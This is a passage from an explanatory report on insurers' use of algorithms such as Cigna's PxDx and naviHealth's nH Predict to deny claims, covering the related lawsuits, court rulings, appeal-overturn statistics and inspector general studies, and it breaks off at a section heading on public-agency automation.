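Cigna could answer that its doctors provide a partial but useful check. A doctor who knows the vitamin D policy by heart might scan 50 claims for that test in a minute and notice a diagnosis that should be on the list. That would be a worthwhile check on the software, but it would fall short of considering each patient's case, as Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that state law expects medical directors to do. The regulator said it would be difficult for them to comply if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output.

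Cigna compares its process favorably with Medicare's, which it says denies mismatched claims administratively and gives the physician no chance to discuss the denial with another doctor. That chance is an advantage, but when a denial is openly automatic, the patient at least knows what happened. Van Terheyden's letter had a doctor's name at the bottom, so it looked like a clinical decision about him.

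### What the judge decided in March 2025

The California case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in July 2023, and Cigna asked the court to dismiss it. When considering such a request, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Judge Dale Drozd did this for most of the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). The order's 1.2-second figure comes from the complaint, which took it from ProPublica. Drozd made no finding about how long anyone spent on a claim.

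The judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the terms of their plans that entitled them to the services. Cigna's coverage policies didn't count because they are guidelines for deciding claims, not the plans themselves. In the *Joint Scheduling Report*, Cigna's lawyers later overstated this ruling, describing it as a finding that nothing the plaintiffs could point to "prohibits the use of a system like PxDx". The judge had found that the complaint was missing the relevant plan terms, and he gave the plaintiffs permission to add them. On their next claim, he ruled against Cigna.

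That claim was for breach of fiduciary duty, the obligation under ERISA to run a plan according to its terms. The plaintiffs allege that their plans require a medical director to decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that it met this requirement because medical directors issued the denials. Judge Drozd rejected Cigna's interpretation, even assuming he owed it deference. In his view, the wording can't reasonably be read to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

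This part of the ruling matters most for meaningful review because it interprets the plan's wording and doesn't depend on the 1.2 seconds. The plaintiffs still have to prove that Cigna's doctors only pushed the button, but the judge has already ruled that doing so isn't enough. A win on this claim could force Cigna to change how it handles claims, which the judge treated as a separate remedy from paying the denied bills.

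Judge Drozd also let the claim under California's Unfair Competition Law go ahead. That claim rests on section 1367.01(e), which reserves such denials for licensed professionals. Cigna again pointed to its doctors, but Drozd replied that, at 1.2 seconds per request, they "allegedly" couldn't even oversee the algorithm. His reasoning suggests that a court may accept a very short review as evidence that no professional made the decision.

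Cigna argued that ERISA overrides the state claim in any case. The judge disagreed because section 1367.01(e) regulates insurance. He reasoned that the law changes the bargain between insurer and customer, since Californians can't give up a professional's review in exchange for a lower premium. He treated the plaintiffs' plans as insured, but Cigna describes them in its answer as employer-sponsored plans that it administers. If they are self-funded, the state law may not apply to them.

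### Three plaintiffs without a PxDx letter

Judge Drozd did look at evidence on one issue, whether PxDx had processed the plaintiffs' insurance claims. Cigna submitted a sworn statement from Julie Kessel, one of its medical officers, saying that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the clinic, which lists the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy. Kessel found no such letter for three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. The plaintiffs argued that Cigna often hides its use of PxDx but offered no evidence of this. The judge therefore found that PxDx hadn't processed these three plaintiffs' insurance claims, and he removed the three from the fiduciary and unfair-competition legal claims.

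A patient can't safely infer from a bad denial how the insurer reached it. Kisting-Leung blamed software when Cigna refused to pay for her ultrasound. Her complaint was plausible, because Cigna's policy covers the ultrasound for women at increased risk of ovarian cancer, among others, and a diagnosis code might well fail to convey that risk. But on the evidence before the judge, the software was not involved in the denial.

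The letters are also a problem for another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch. He says a 2016 letter mentioned PxDx. The judge dismissed two of his claims as too late but kept the fiduciary claim, because it wasn't clear that he had actual knowledge of the practice before ProPublica's article appeared. In its answer, Cigna denies sending the 2016 letter. Cigna could eventually use the missing letter against him as well, at least for that treatment.

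### The case since then

The plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August 2026, names only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh as plaintiffs. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses under oath.

Much of this evidence will also be used in *Snyder v. Cigna*, a similar class action filed in Connecticut in November 2023 under ERISA and state unfair-competition law. The lawyers in the two cases have agreed to question each Cigna witness only once. According to Law360's running case page, *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023), Cigna asked the court to dismiss the suit in March 2024, arguing that the plaintiffs misunderstood PxDx and relied on a misleading article. ProPublica's article also led to inquiries in Congress. According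 to HealthLeaders, a House committee investigated Cigna, while a Senate subcommittee looked at algorithmic denials in Medicare Advantage.

On October 30, 2026, the California plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reported for Law360. They say a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case. That is easy to believe, since the claims are for a few hundred dollars each and hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover that amount.

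Cigna had already set out its main objections in 2025. It said that the reasons for denial differ "from claim to claim", that some patients appealed and others didn't, and that many never received a bill. This is slightly at odds with its position that its doctors could decide these claims quickly from a policy and a few codes, though the two don't quite contradict each other. A particular test may have been necessary for some patients and not others, while Cigna may have handled all the denials the same way. The plaintiffs need the court to focus on that process rather than on the differences between patients that Cigna emphasizes.

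The parties proposed January 11, 2027, as the deadline for Cigna's response. The trial date is November 30, 2027.

### An earlier case at Aetna

A medical director can decide a claim without reading the records even when no software is involved. Jay Ken Iinuma, a former medical director at Aetna, testified under oath in 2016 that he didn't look at patients' medical records when he decided on coverage. He said he followed Aetna's training and relied on nurses, who read the records and made recommendations to him. He was testifying in a suit by Gillen Washington, a patient with an immune disorder, after Aetna refused to cover one of Washington's infusions.

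CNN reported the testimony in February 2018, and California's insurance commissioner opened an investigation. Aetna replied that it gives its medical directors all the records a clinic submits, along with a nurse's summary, and trains them to review the available information.

Even by Iinuma's account, somebody at Aetna had read the file. He could have learned much more about a patient from a careful nurse's summary than a doctor at Cigna could from two codes, and he might have needed only a minute to act on it. The time a doctor takes to sign is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who read the file beforehand and what they passed on.

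## Do clinicians decide for themselves when a model predicts how long care should last?

naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company, manages post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that patients receive after a hospital stay. By the company's account, a nurse or therapist follows each patient through the stay, and a physician reviews the clinical information before denying anything. That is far more attention than a claim received under Cigna's PxDx, even on Cigna's own description. The dispute at naviHealth is about the length of stay that a tool called nH Predict estimates, and about how free the staff are to depart from it.

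### From the patient's details to a review date

The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar past patients, according to ClassAction.org's summary of the main lawsuit, *UnitedHealth Group’s ‘Flawed’ AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage*. Its database covers about six million people, according to a newsletter article critical of the insurers, HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

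UnitedHealth's lawyers describe what happens next in detail in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), citing sworn statements by staff. nH Predict produces a report that estimates how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much function she will regain, and how much therapy and help at home she will need. The report also lists where similar patients went when they left.

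A care coordinator, such as a registered nurse or physical therapist, uses the report to plan the patient's discharge, for example by ordering safety equipment for her home. The coordinator also uses it to help choose when to next review whether the patient still needs the facility. For that review, the coordinator collects records from the facility, then either authorizes more days or refers the case to a medical director. Coordinators can't deny care. The medical director applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and, according to UnitedHealth, doesn't rely on nH Predict. If coverage is to end, the patient receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage.

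A prediction that is accurate on average can still be wrong for every patient. If half of a group of similar patients left after 12 days and half after 22, the average stay is 17 days, but no patient left after 17 days. If some of those stays ended because an insurer stopped paying, the average also partly reflects insurers' past decisions.

### How a prediction can matter when only doctors deny

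The predicted date can affect who loses coverage even if no physician looks at it. A medical director can deny only the cases that coordinators refer, and the prediction helps determine when coordinators review them. If two patients are recovering equally slowly, the one with the shorter prediction may be reviewed a week earlier. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgment and that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway. It's reasonable to check on patients around the time they are likely to be ready to leave, but the timing still gives some patients more chances to lose coverage than others.

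EviCore's algorithm can have a similar effect before care begins, though its owner, Cigna, says it only speeds up approvals. The algorithm, which ProPublica reported some insiders call "the dial", scores each request's chance of approval. In ProPublica's example, EviCore could send reviewers every request that scores below 95 percent if it wanted more denials, or only those below 75 percent if it wanted fewer. EviCore's threshold and naviHealth's review date both affect how many patients' cases reach someone who can deny care, although neither denies care itself.

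According to UnitedHealth Group, naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators working on continuing stays and about 122 medical directors across the whole company. The coordinators deal directly with patients and facilities and can approve care. Denials come from the physicians, who probably depend heavily on the records that coordinators collect. Pressure on the coordinators could therefore increase denials even if nobody tells a physician to deny more. The assurance that only physicians deny care doesn't address this possibility.

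The allegations about naviHealth cast doubt on the reviewer's authority to disagree with the prediction, which a log might not reveal. A log might show that a coordinator read for an hour and called the facility several times, even if the coordinator felt obliged to follow the prediction. With a fixed-rule screen such as PxDx, a log showing that the doctor never opened the file would be strong evidence that the review was not meaningful.

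### What the evidence of pressure consists of

The most specific evidence is a reported target for staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length nH Predict estimated. Healthcare Finance News cites an investigation by the health news outlet STAT as the source. HEALTH CARE un-covered attributes the target to naviHealth's internal documents and dates it to 2023. No court has yet ruled on what the target required or how managers applied it.

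One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so the target probably applied to the average across a coordinator's patients rather than to each patient separately. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients, each predicted to stay 20 days. The predictions add up to 400 days, and the target allows four more. If one patient gets an infection and needs an extra week, the coordinator is three days over and can meet the target only if other patients leave earlier than predicted.

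Such a target would give the coordinator a reason other than the patient's condition to end a stay, even if a manager could defend it as a measure of how well staff plan discharges.

The lawsuit also alleges, according to ClassAction.org's summary, that employees who deviate from the prediction "are disciplined and terminated", whether or not the extra care is justified. UnitedHealth denies nearly all the lawsuit's allegations, and no court has decided whether this one is true.

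STAT's reporting gives the claim of pressure some independent support. STAT found that UnitedHealth pressured medical staff to cut off payments "in lockstep" with the algorithm, according to KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege*. The reporters used internal sources, confidential company documents and court records, as Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI* describes. Their findings don't show how often a coordinator followed the algorithm's prediction against her own judgment.

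UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it doesn't use nH Predict for coverage determinations, which it bases on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. In a 2026 court memorandum, it said more specifically that medical directors never relied on the tool to deny prior authorization, and that coordinators haven't used it in any part of those reviews since May 2023, which suggests that they did before then. More importantly, UnitedHealth's statements could be literally true even if managers judged coordinators by how closely stays matched the prediction.

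STAT also reported that UnitedHealth had used fixed restrictions on rehabilitation care. According to *UnitedHealth said to use secret rules to restrict rehab care*, a short retelling by the financial news service TheFly, internal documents showed that the company routed many patients for a quick denial under criteria that they and their doctors didn't know about. In early November 2023, managers told the clinicians who first review referrals to stop following the restrictions and use more of their own discretion. If the retelling is accurate, these clinicians had less discretion before November than their qualifications would suggest.

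### The "90 percent error rate"

Many articles and social media posts say that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. This figure is an allegation in the lawsuit, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, not on a test of the tool's predictions. Healthcare Finance News says federal administrative law judges heard these appeals, while HEALTH CARE un-covered refers to appeals more generally.

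The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, leaving 9,980 denials that nobody had checked. The patients who appealed may have had unusually strong cases. The same limitation applies to federal investigators' finding that plans overturned 97 percent of appealed denials handled by naviHealth. A denial can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the prediction, so a reversal doesn't prove that the prediction was wrong.

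### The Senate's figures

In October 2024 the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on coverage of post-acute care by UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna. UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9 percent of prior authorization requests for this care in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

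The report also found that in 2022 UnitedHealthcare and CVS denied requests for post-acute care at about three times their overall denial rates, and Humana at more than 16 times its overall rate. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients with complex needs, rose by 54 percent from 2020 to 2022.

The timing fits the lawsuit's account, because naviHealth began managing post-acute care for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019. But the cause is hard to isolate, because UnitedHealthcare brought in a new company, new staff and a new tool at about the same time, and it was automating other parts of the process as well. 2020 is also an awkward year to measure from, since insurers relaxed some prior authorization rules early in the pandemic.

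The figures are also for prior authorization decisions, which determine whether a patient can enter a facility, whereas the plaintiffs in the lawsuit mostly complain that coverage ended too soon after they entered one. The overall post-acute rate includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict. If the same was true for Humana's patients, the tool can't explain Humana's 54 percent rise.

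None of this rules out an effect. Comparing similar patients at insurers with and without the tool, before and after 2019, would come closer to showing one, but it would not show how many of the added denials were wrong.

### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered says that UnitedHealthcare covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, until an algorithm determined that his rehabilitation was done. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. A lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 now includes several other patients or their estates.

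In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken's records show the fractures, that he had physical therapy in early July 2022, and that it didn't cover his care after the denial. It denies or says it can't confirm most of the rest.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. To rule on the dismissed claims, he would have had to decide whether patients were entitled to more benefits or whether the clinical decisions were reasonable. The two surviving claims, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, depend on UnitedHealthcare's plan documents, which say that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions. In June 2025 the judge clarified that the contract claims cover only breaches of those documents.

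The case therefore raises a question close to the one in the Cigna suit, about what counts as a physician making a decision. UnitedHealth describes the issue as whether it used nH Predict "in place of" physicians. That wording favors the company, because a physician did review the cases. But the plan documents also say that staff and physicians decide "based on the appropriateness of care and services and existence of coverage". The plaintiffs can argue that a decision made to meet a target has a different basis, even if a physician signs it.

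UnitedHealth asked in August 2025 to split discovery into two stages. The first would have covered only whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny nursing facility care to the named plaintiffs. UnitedHealth would then have sought judgment on their claims before discovery of the broader evidence. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September because the individual and class claims were too closely connected. UnitedHealth later said that it had never tried to limit the first stage to the named plaintiffs, although the passage Elkins quotes from its earlier brief refers specifically to them.

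### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

Elkins ruled on seven groups of requests in March 2026. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports that she denied the third and fifth groups, which concerned finances and staff incentives, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) shows that she granted both in part.

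| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | Elkins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Material on nursing facility claims since 2017, and documents discussing nH Predict | Material on facilities that don't use the tool, and a broad request about medical standards |
| Development of nH Predict | How it works, its goals, and who developed it | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
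| Finances | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on projected savings | The companies' general value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Government inquiries into AI in post-acute claims | Internal inquiries into other algorithms |
| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline records for coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Discipline records for all other naviHealth employees |
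| AI Review Board | Its review of nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| Coverage notices | Staff involved in notices to 300 patients, and those who train staff to use the tool | Names of all the thousands of staff involved |

The second row includes documents on whether naviHealth designed the tool "to supplant physician decision-making". UnitedHealth objected that the request wrongly assumed the tool makes coverage decisions. Elkins replied that the parties will have to argue that question later, so the company couldn't withhold the evidence based on its own answer. She considered UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict "at the heart" of the claims. UnitedHealth had also agreed to produce much of this material.

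She treated the source code differently because the remaining claims are about the contract. The code would help show how the tool calculates a prediction of 17 days, but a plaintiff needs to know what a coordinator was required to do with that prediction. A training slide or a performance review is more likely to show that.

The fifth row is the most relevant to whether staff decide independently. UnitedHealth had offered records on medical directors who handled nursing facility claims, and Elkins extended this to the coordinators. She also included the period before July 2019, when UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict, because changes in incentives, discipline or denials could be circumstantial evidence of a breach. She cited the Senate report to explain why the earlier period was relevant, but did not find that the tool had caused the increase.

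### The disputes of 2026

UnitedHealth originally had 21 days to produce the documents. The deadline moved to April 29 (Hilton, 2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*), and *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (Elkins, 2026) later allowed more time. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) then gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to seek class certification and set December 6, 2027, as the date by which the case should be ready for trial.

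In August, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) asked to add the filed-rate doctrine as another defense. Under that doctrine, customers generally can't sue for damages by claiming that a rate filed with a regulator was too high. The defense matters because the plaintiffs want to base their losses on the price of the insurance. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that patients overpaid because they didn't get the claims review that UnitedHealthcare had promised. A court could apply that theory to everyone who paid a premium, without deciding whether each denial was wrong.

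If the defense succeeds, the plaintiffs may have to rely on their alternative claim for compensation for the alleged breaches themselves. Those losses would probably vary much more from patient to patient, which could make a class action harder. The defense could also defeat the overpayment theory without any finding about who made the decisions. The plaintiffs said that UnitedHealth had raised the defense far too late, and that they would need to find out what regulators knew about the practice when reviewing the plans.

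Elkins allowed the defense on September 1, according to a minute entry from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026). She didn't decide whether the defense is right. She also extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to October 14 and told both sides to propose changes to the other dates, so the class certification deadline may move too.

### *Barrows v. Humana*

Humana faces a similar suit in Kentucky over the same tool. JoAnne Barrows and Susan Hagood filed it in December 2023, and their *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that Humana used nH Predict to override treating physicians' judgments about the care patients needed. *Plaintiffs’ First Amended Class Action Complaint* adds three plaintiffs and alleges that Humana didn't disclose the practice. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, Humana is still defending the case.

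Documents about naviHealth's design of the tool could be relevant to both suits. The evidence of pressure may be harder to apply to the Humana suit, because that depends on whether the 1 percent target covered Humana's patients and on who at Humana or naviHealth made the final decision to deny.

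## What do successful appeals show about the first review?

When a patient appeals a denial, the insurer has to decide the same request again. The overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that insurers reverse, is high for some kinds of care. It covers only the denials that somebody appealed, and a reversal doesn't show what the first reviewer did, though critics often cite the rate as proof that nobody considered the case properly the first time.

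### Skilled nursing admissions in June 2024

The Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the US health department published two studies of prior authorization in Medicare Advantage in June 2026. The better-known one, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. The 19 Medicare Advantage organizations it examined, which are the parent companies of the plans, denied 12 percent of the requests they processed in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the companies reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials.

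Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), a blog's copy of a MedPage Today article, lists about 109,400 requests, 13,500 denials, 2,445 appeals and 2,313 reversals. UnitedHealth Group received 42 percent of the appeals and reversed the denial in 99.7 percent of them. This raised the average, but the other 18 companies together still reversed about 91 percent.

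The contractor naviHealth processed half of the requests and denied 14 percent of those. Insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11 percent, and other contractors denied 9 percent. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

In *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, LeadingAge, which represents providers of care for older people, blames naviHealth's software for these reversals. The published figures don't establish this, because they compare companies and don't separate requests by whether software was involved. If coordinators stopped using nH Predict in prior authorization reviews in May 2023, as UnitedHealth says, the 97 percent figure isn't evidence about that tool, because the requests in the study came a year later.

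Insurers and their contractors denied 40 percent of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. According to LeadingAge, some insurers said these patients could return to their nursing home and get occasional skilled care there. Others said that some were too impaired to "meaningfully participate" in daily therapy. These reasons will apply to some residents but not others, so each patient's case needs close review. The 40 percent rate doesn't show whether reviewers gave each case that attention or denied requests simply because the patient lived in a nursing home.

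### Two more expensive kinds of care

The companion study, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers long-term acute care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation facilities. Insurers denied far more of these requests (65 percent for long-term acute care and 54 percent for inpatient rehabilitation) but reversed far fewer of the appealed denials (36 and 43 percent, respectively).

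The averages combine very different reversal rates. For inpatient rehabilitation, Humana reversed 14 percent of appealed denials and Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan 86 percent. CVS Health reversed only 10 percent for long-term acute care hospitals, but Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* puts the company's rate for inpatient rehabilitation above 80 percent. A general willingness to reverse denials on appeal can't explain both of CVS's figures. The difference could come from the criteria for each service, the contractors who made the first decisions or the documents that hospitals sent.

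### What about the denials nobody appealed?

The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, begins *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* by saying that plans overturn nearly all denials of admission to skilled nursing care. This is true only of denials that were appealed, a major qualification that the opening omits, although the Center gives the correct figures further down.

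In an example with 1,000 denials of skilled nursing admission, patients appeal 180, and insurers reverse 171 of those and uphold nine. Nobody knows what would have happened if patients had appealed the other 820. The share of all denials that were reversible could therefore be anywhere from 17.1 percent, if insurers would have upheld all 820, to 99.1 percent, if they would have reversed them all. This range spans 82 percentage points because 82 percent of the denials were never appealed.

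The same calculation works for the other two services, using the appeal rates in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

| | Skilled nursing | Long-term acute care | Inpatient rehabilitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 12% | 65% | 54% |
| Denials appealed | 18% | 36% | 31% |
| Appealed denials reversed | 95% | 36% | 43% |
| Reversible denials, lowest possible share | 17.1% | 13.0% | 13.3% |
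| Reversible denials, highest possible share | 99.1% | 77.0% | 82.3% |
| Reversals per 1,000 requests | 21 | 84 | 72 |

The lowest possible shares are close together even though the overturn rates are far apart. The last row shows that a patient who asked for long-term acute care was about four times as likely to be denied and then win a reversal as one who asked for skilled nursing, because insurers denied far more of the requests for long-term acute care.

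All these figures describe what insurers did or would have done on appeal. They don't give a minimum or maximum for how many denials were wrong, because an insurer can uphold a bad denial or reverse a sound one.

Narrowing the range requires knowing how patients who appeal differ from those who don't. A doctor or relative is more likely to put effort into a case that looks winnable. If this were the only difference, the unappealed denials would tend to be weaker cases, and insurers would have reversed fewer than 95 percent of them had they been appealed.

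But people also give up for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case, and some of those who most need nursing care may be the least able to appeal. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told Connole (2026), in *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*, that older people with cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal. Their relatives may be new to the process and in the middle of a family crisis. The Medicare Rights Center hears from callers who don't know how to begin and from others who can't wait for an answer. LeadingAge reports that skilled nursing appeals took six days on average and that 17 percent took ten days or more, often while the patient was still in the hospital.

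If insurers would have reversed the unappealed denials at half the rate of the appealed ones, the reversible share would be about 56 percent. That guess seems reasonable, but the study gives no reason to prefer it to 30 or 80 percent.

Better data could narrow the range without any new medical review. Hospitals probably differ in how readily they appeal. If one hospital appealed 90 percent of its denials and insurers reversed 95 percent of those, the reversible share there would be between 85.5 and 95.5 percent. That result would apply elsewhere only if the hospital's patients and paperwork were typical. A more direct method is to have other clinicians re-decide a random sample of unappealed denials, ideally without knowing the first decision.

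### Three reasons for the same reversal

Imagine that an insurer refuses to admit a woman with a broken hip to a skilled nursing facility, on the ground that she doesn't need daily therapy. She appeals and wins. Her therapist's notes say that she can't yet stand without help. There are at least three possible accounts of the first review:

- The notes were in the file, and the reviewer didn't read them.
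- The reviewer read the notes and wrongly concluded that therapy at home would be enough.
- The hospital hadn't sent the notes, and supplied them with the appeal.

The 2026 studies count each of the three accounts as one denial, one appeal and one reversal, so the published findings don't distinguish them. Only the first is clearly a failure to consider the case. In the second, the reviewer may have considered it carefully and made a mistake, or the two reviewers may have disagreed about a borderline case. In the third, the hospital may have been at fault.

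AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, makes a similar complaint. According to Connole, it said that the inspector general gives no context on the reasons for denials, and so can't distinguish denials over a missing document or an out-of-network provider from those based on clinical judgment. It also said that reversals frequently happen because a provider's office sends information missing from the first request. This is a fair criticism of the data, but in the statement Connole reports, AHIP doesn't say how many reversals have this cause.

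Even if missing documents explained most reversals, the first review could still have been inadequate, because a competent reviewer who lacks the therapist's notes can ask for them. The quality of the review would depend a good deal on whether the insurer asked and how long it gave the hospital to answer.

The inspector general's skilled nursing report draws a stronger conclusion from the reversals. It treats each one as a case in which the patient had to appeal for services that were "medically necessary and covered by Medicare", according to a passage quoted in a letter from two members of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). That may be right about what the patient needed without showing much about what the first reviewer could have known. Yaver points out that a patient's condition can also change between the two decisions.

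KFF suggests that insurers may also sometimes reverse a denial to avoid a longer dispute. If an insurer upholds its denial, the appeal can go to an independent reviewer, and a loss there lowers the plan's star rating, Medicare's public quality score. An insurer that expects few appeals might find it cheaper to concede most of them.

This can't be the only explanation, because the same insurers upheld most appealed denials for the other two services. But insurers may have less incentive to concede those appeals, because conceding costs more. KFF cites average payments in traditional Medicare of $16,000 for a skilled nursing stay, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for long-term acute care. If insurers do weigh costs this way, the appeal decision is not a neutral check on the first reviewer either.

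The Better Medicare Alliance, which represents Medicare Advantage plans, objected that the data are from 2024. It said that insurers have since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations across their markets, including more than 15 percent of those in Medicare Advantage. Fewer requirements would spare many patients the wait but wouldn't show that reviewers now treat the remaining requests differently.

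### The 2022 file review

HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) had already used a stronger method, a random sample of all the denials that 15 of the largest companies issued in the first week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. Investigators selected 250 refusals of prior authorization and 250 refusals to pay for care already given, then excluded 70 cases that didn't fit the study.

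Experts in medical coding checked each remaining case against Medicare's rules. In 162 cases a physician also read the medical records and judged whether the service was necessary. If the physician thought it was necessary or wanted a second opinion, a panel of three physicians discussed the case until they agreed. This procedure slightly favored the insurers, because one physician could decide for the insurer, but only the panel could decide against it. However, everyone involved knew that the insurer had refused the request.

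The investigators estimated that 13 percent of the prior authorization denials that week (1,631 of 12,273) met Medicare's coverage rules, as did 18 percent of the payment denials.

According to a legal commentary co-written by Pandya, AHIP called the sample "extraordinarily small" because it covered 247 prior authorization requests and only 33 of them raised concerns. If treated as a simple random sample, it gives an estimate with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points either way, which is still far more informative than a range of 17 to 99 percent.

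Overturn rates on appeal can be misleading on their own. Healthcare Dive reported that insurers reversed 75 percent of appealed denials between 2014 and 2016, but that patients and providers appealed only 1 percent of denials. The file review covered different years and a different mix of services, but the gap between its 13 or 18 percent and this 75 percent is hard to explain unless appealed cases are unusual or win for reasons that aren't in the original file.

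The 13 percent can't replace the data missing from the 2026 figures, though, because it covers every kind of service, including scans and walkers, and the investigators found that post-acute stays were among the most prominent types of wrongly denied care.

The file review could also help identify causes. One insurer refused a follow-up MRI of a growth on a patient's adrenal gland because its own criteria required a year's wait for growths under two centimeters. Medicare had no such restriction, and the physicians found that the original request already showed why the scan was necessary. The insurer's reviewer may have read every page, and a more attentive reviewer following the same criterion would also have denied the scan.

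In another case, an insurer denied Botox for a bladder condition because it said it lacked records of the patient's earlier treatment. The request had included those records, but the file doesn't show whether the reviewer never opened them or opened them and missed the relevant page.

Some payment denials never got the human review they were supposed to have. One insurer's system should have sent certain physical therapy claims to staff, but a programming error prevented this, and the software treated an in-network provider as out of network. The insurer found the error only after the inspector general asked for the file, and said the error might have affected 163 other payment requests.

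These results cover 2019. The adrenal denial would be harder to defend now, because CMS restricted plans' use of their own criteria in January 2024. The 2026 studies add evidence from after that change and compare contractors on particular services. They don't repeat the physicians' review, so they can't show whether the share of wrong denials has risen or fallen.

### The data the inspector general asked for

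The inspector general's main recommendation in 2026 was that CMS regularly collect data on each prior authorization request, including the type of service and the contractor that handled it. The inspector general also asked CMS to fix whatever problems in first reviews cause so many skilled nursing denials to be reversed, and to find out why denial rates differ so much between companies and for nursing home residents. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the five recommendations, and all remain open. An update is due on December 7, 2026. According to KFF, CMS has begun a pilot that collects data by plan and service, and it expects to require such data starting in 2027. KFF thinks the data won't be available for several years.

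Data on each request would let CMS compare naviHealth with other contractors for similar patients and the same service. But service type and contractor wouldn't show why an insurer reversed a denial, or whether software had recommended that denial. Yaver proposes that insurers explain each reversal, which would take little extra work. The explanations could distinguish cases where a document arrived late from cases where a reviewer overlooked one. Insurers would have a reason to prefer the first explanation, so someone would need to check a sample of the files.

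Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked UnitedHealthcare in July 2026 for its records on post-acute care appeals since 2023. They also asked how many of its reviewers are physicians and what policies prevent predictive tools from "unduly influencing" clinicians.

The inspector general is also returning to the earlier method in a third study, which will review medical records for a sample of cases to estimate how often insurers denied post-acute admissions that met Medicare's rules. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations’ Use of Prior Authorization for Post-Acute Care* (2024), the project page for the current series, lists the study as announced in May 2026. The series should finish in fiscal year 2028.

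## What happened when public agencies automated benefit decisions?

Public agencies automated benefit decisions early, and several of their systems have already been through audits, inquiries and rulings, which the insurance lawsuits still lack. Michigan reopened more than 60,000 of its own decisions. Where the systems failed, either nobody looked at the case, or an official looked at it but lacked the necessary information or the power to act on it.

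### Fraud findings in Michigan

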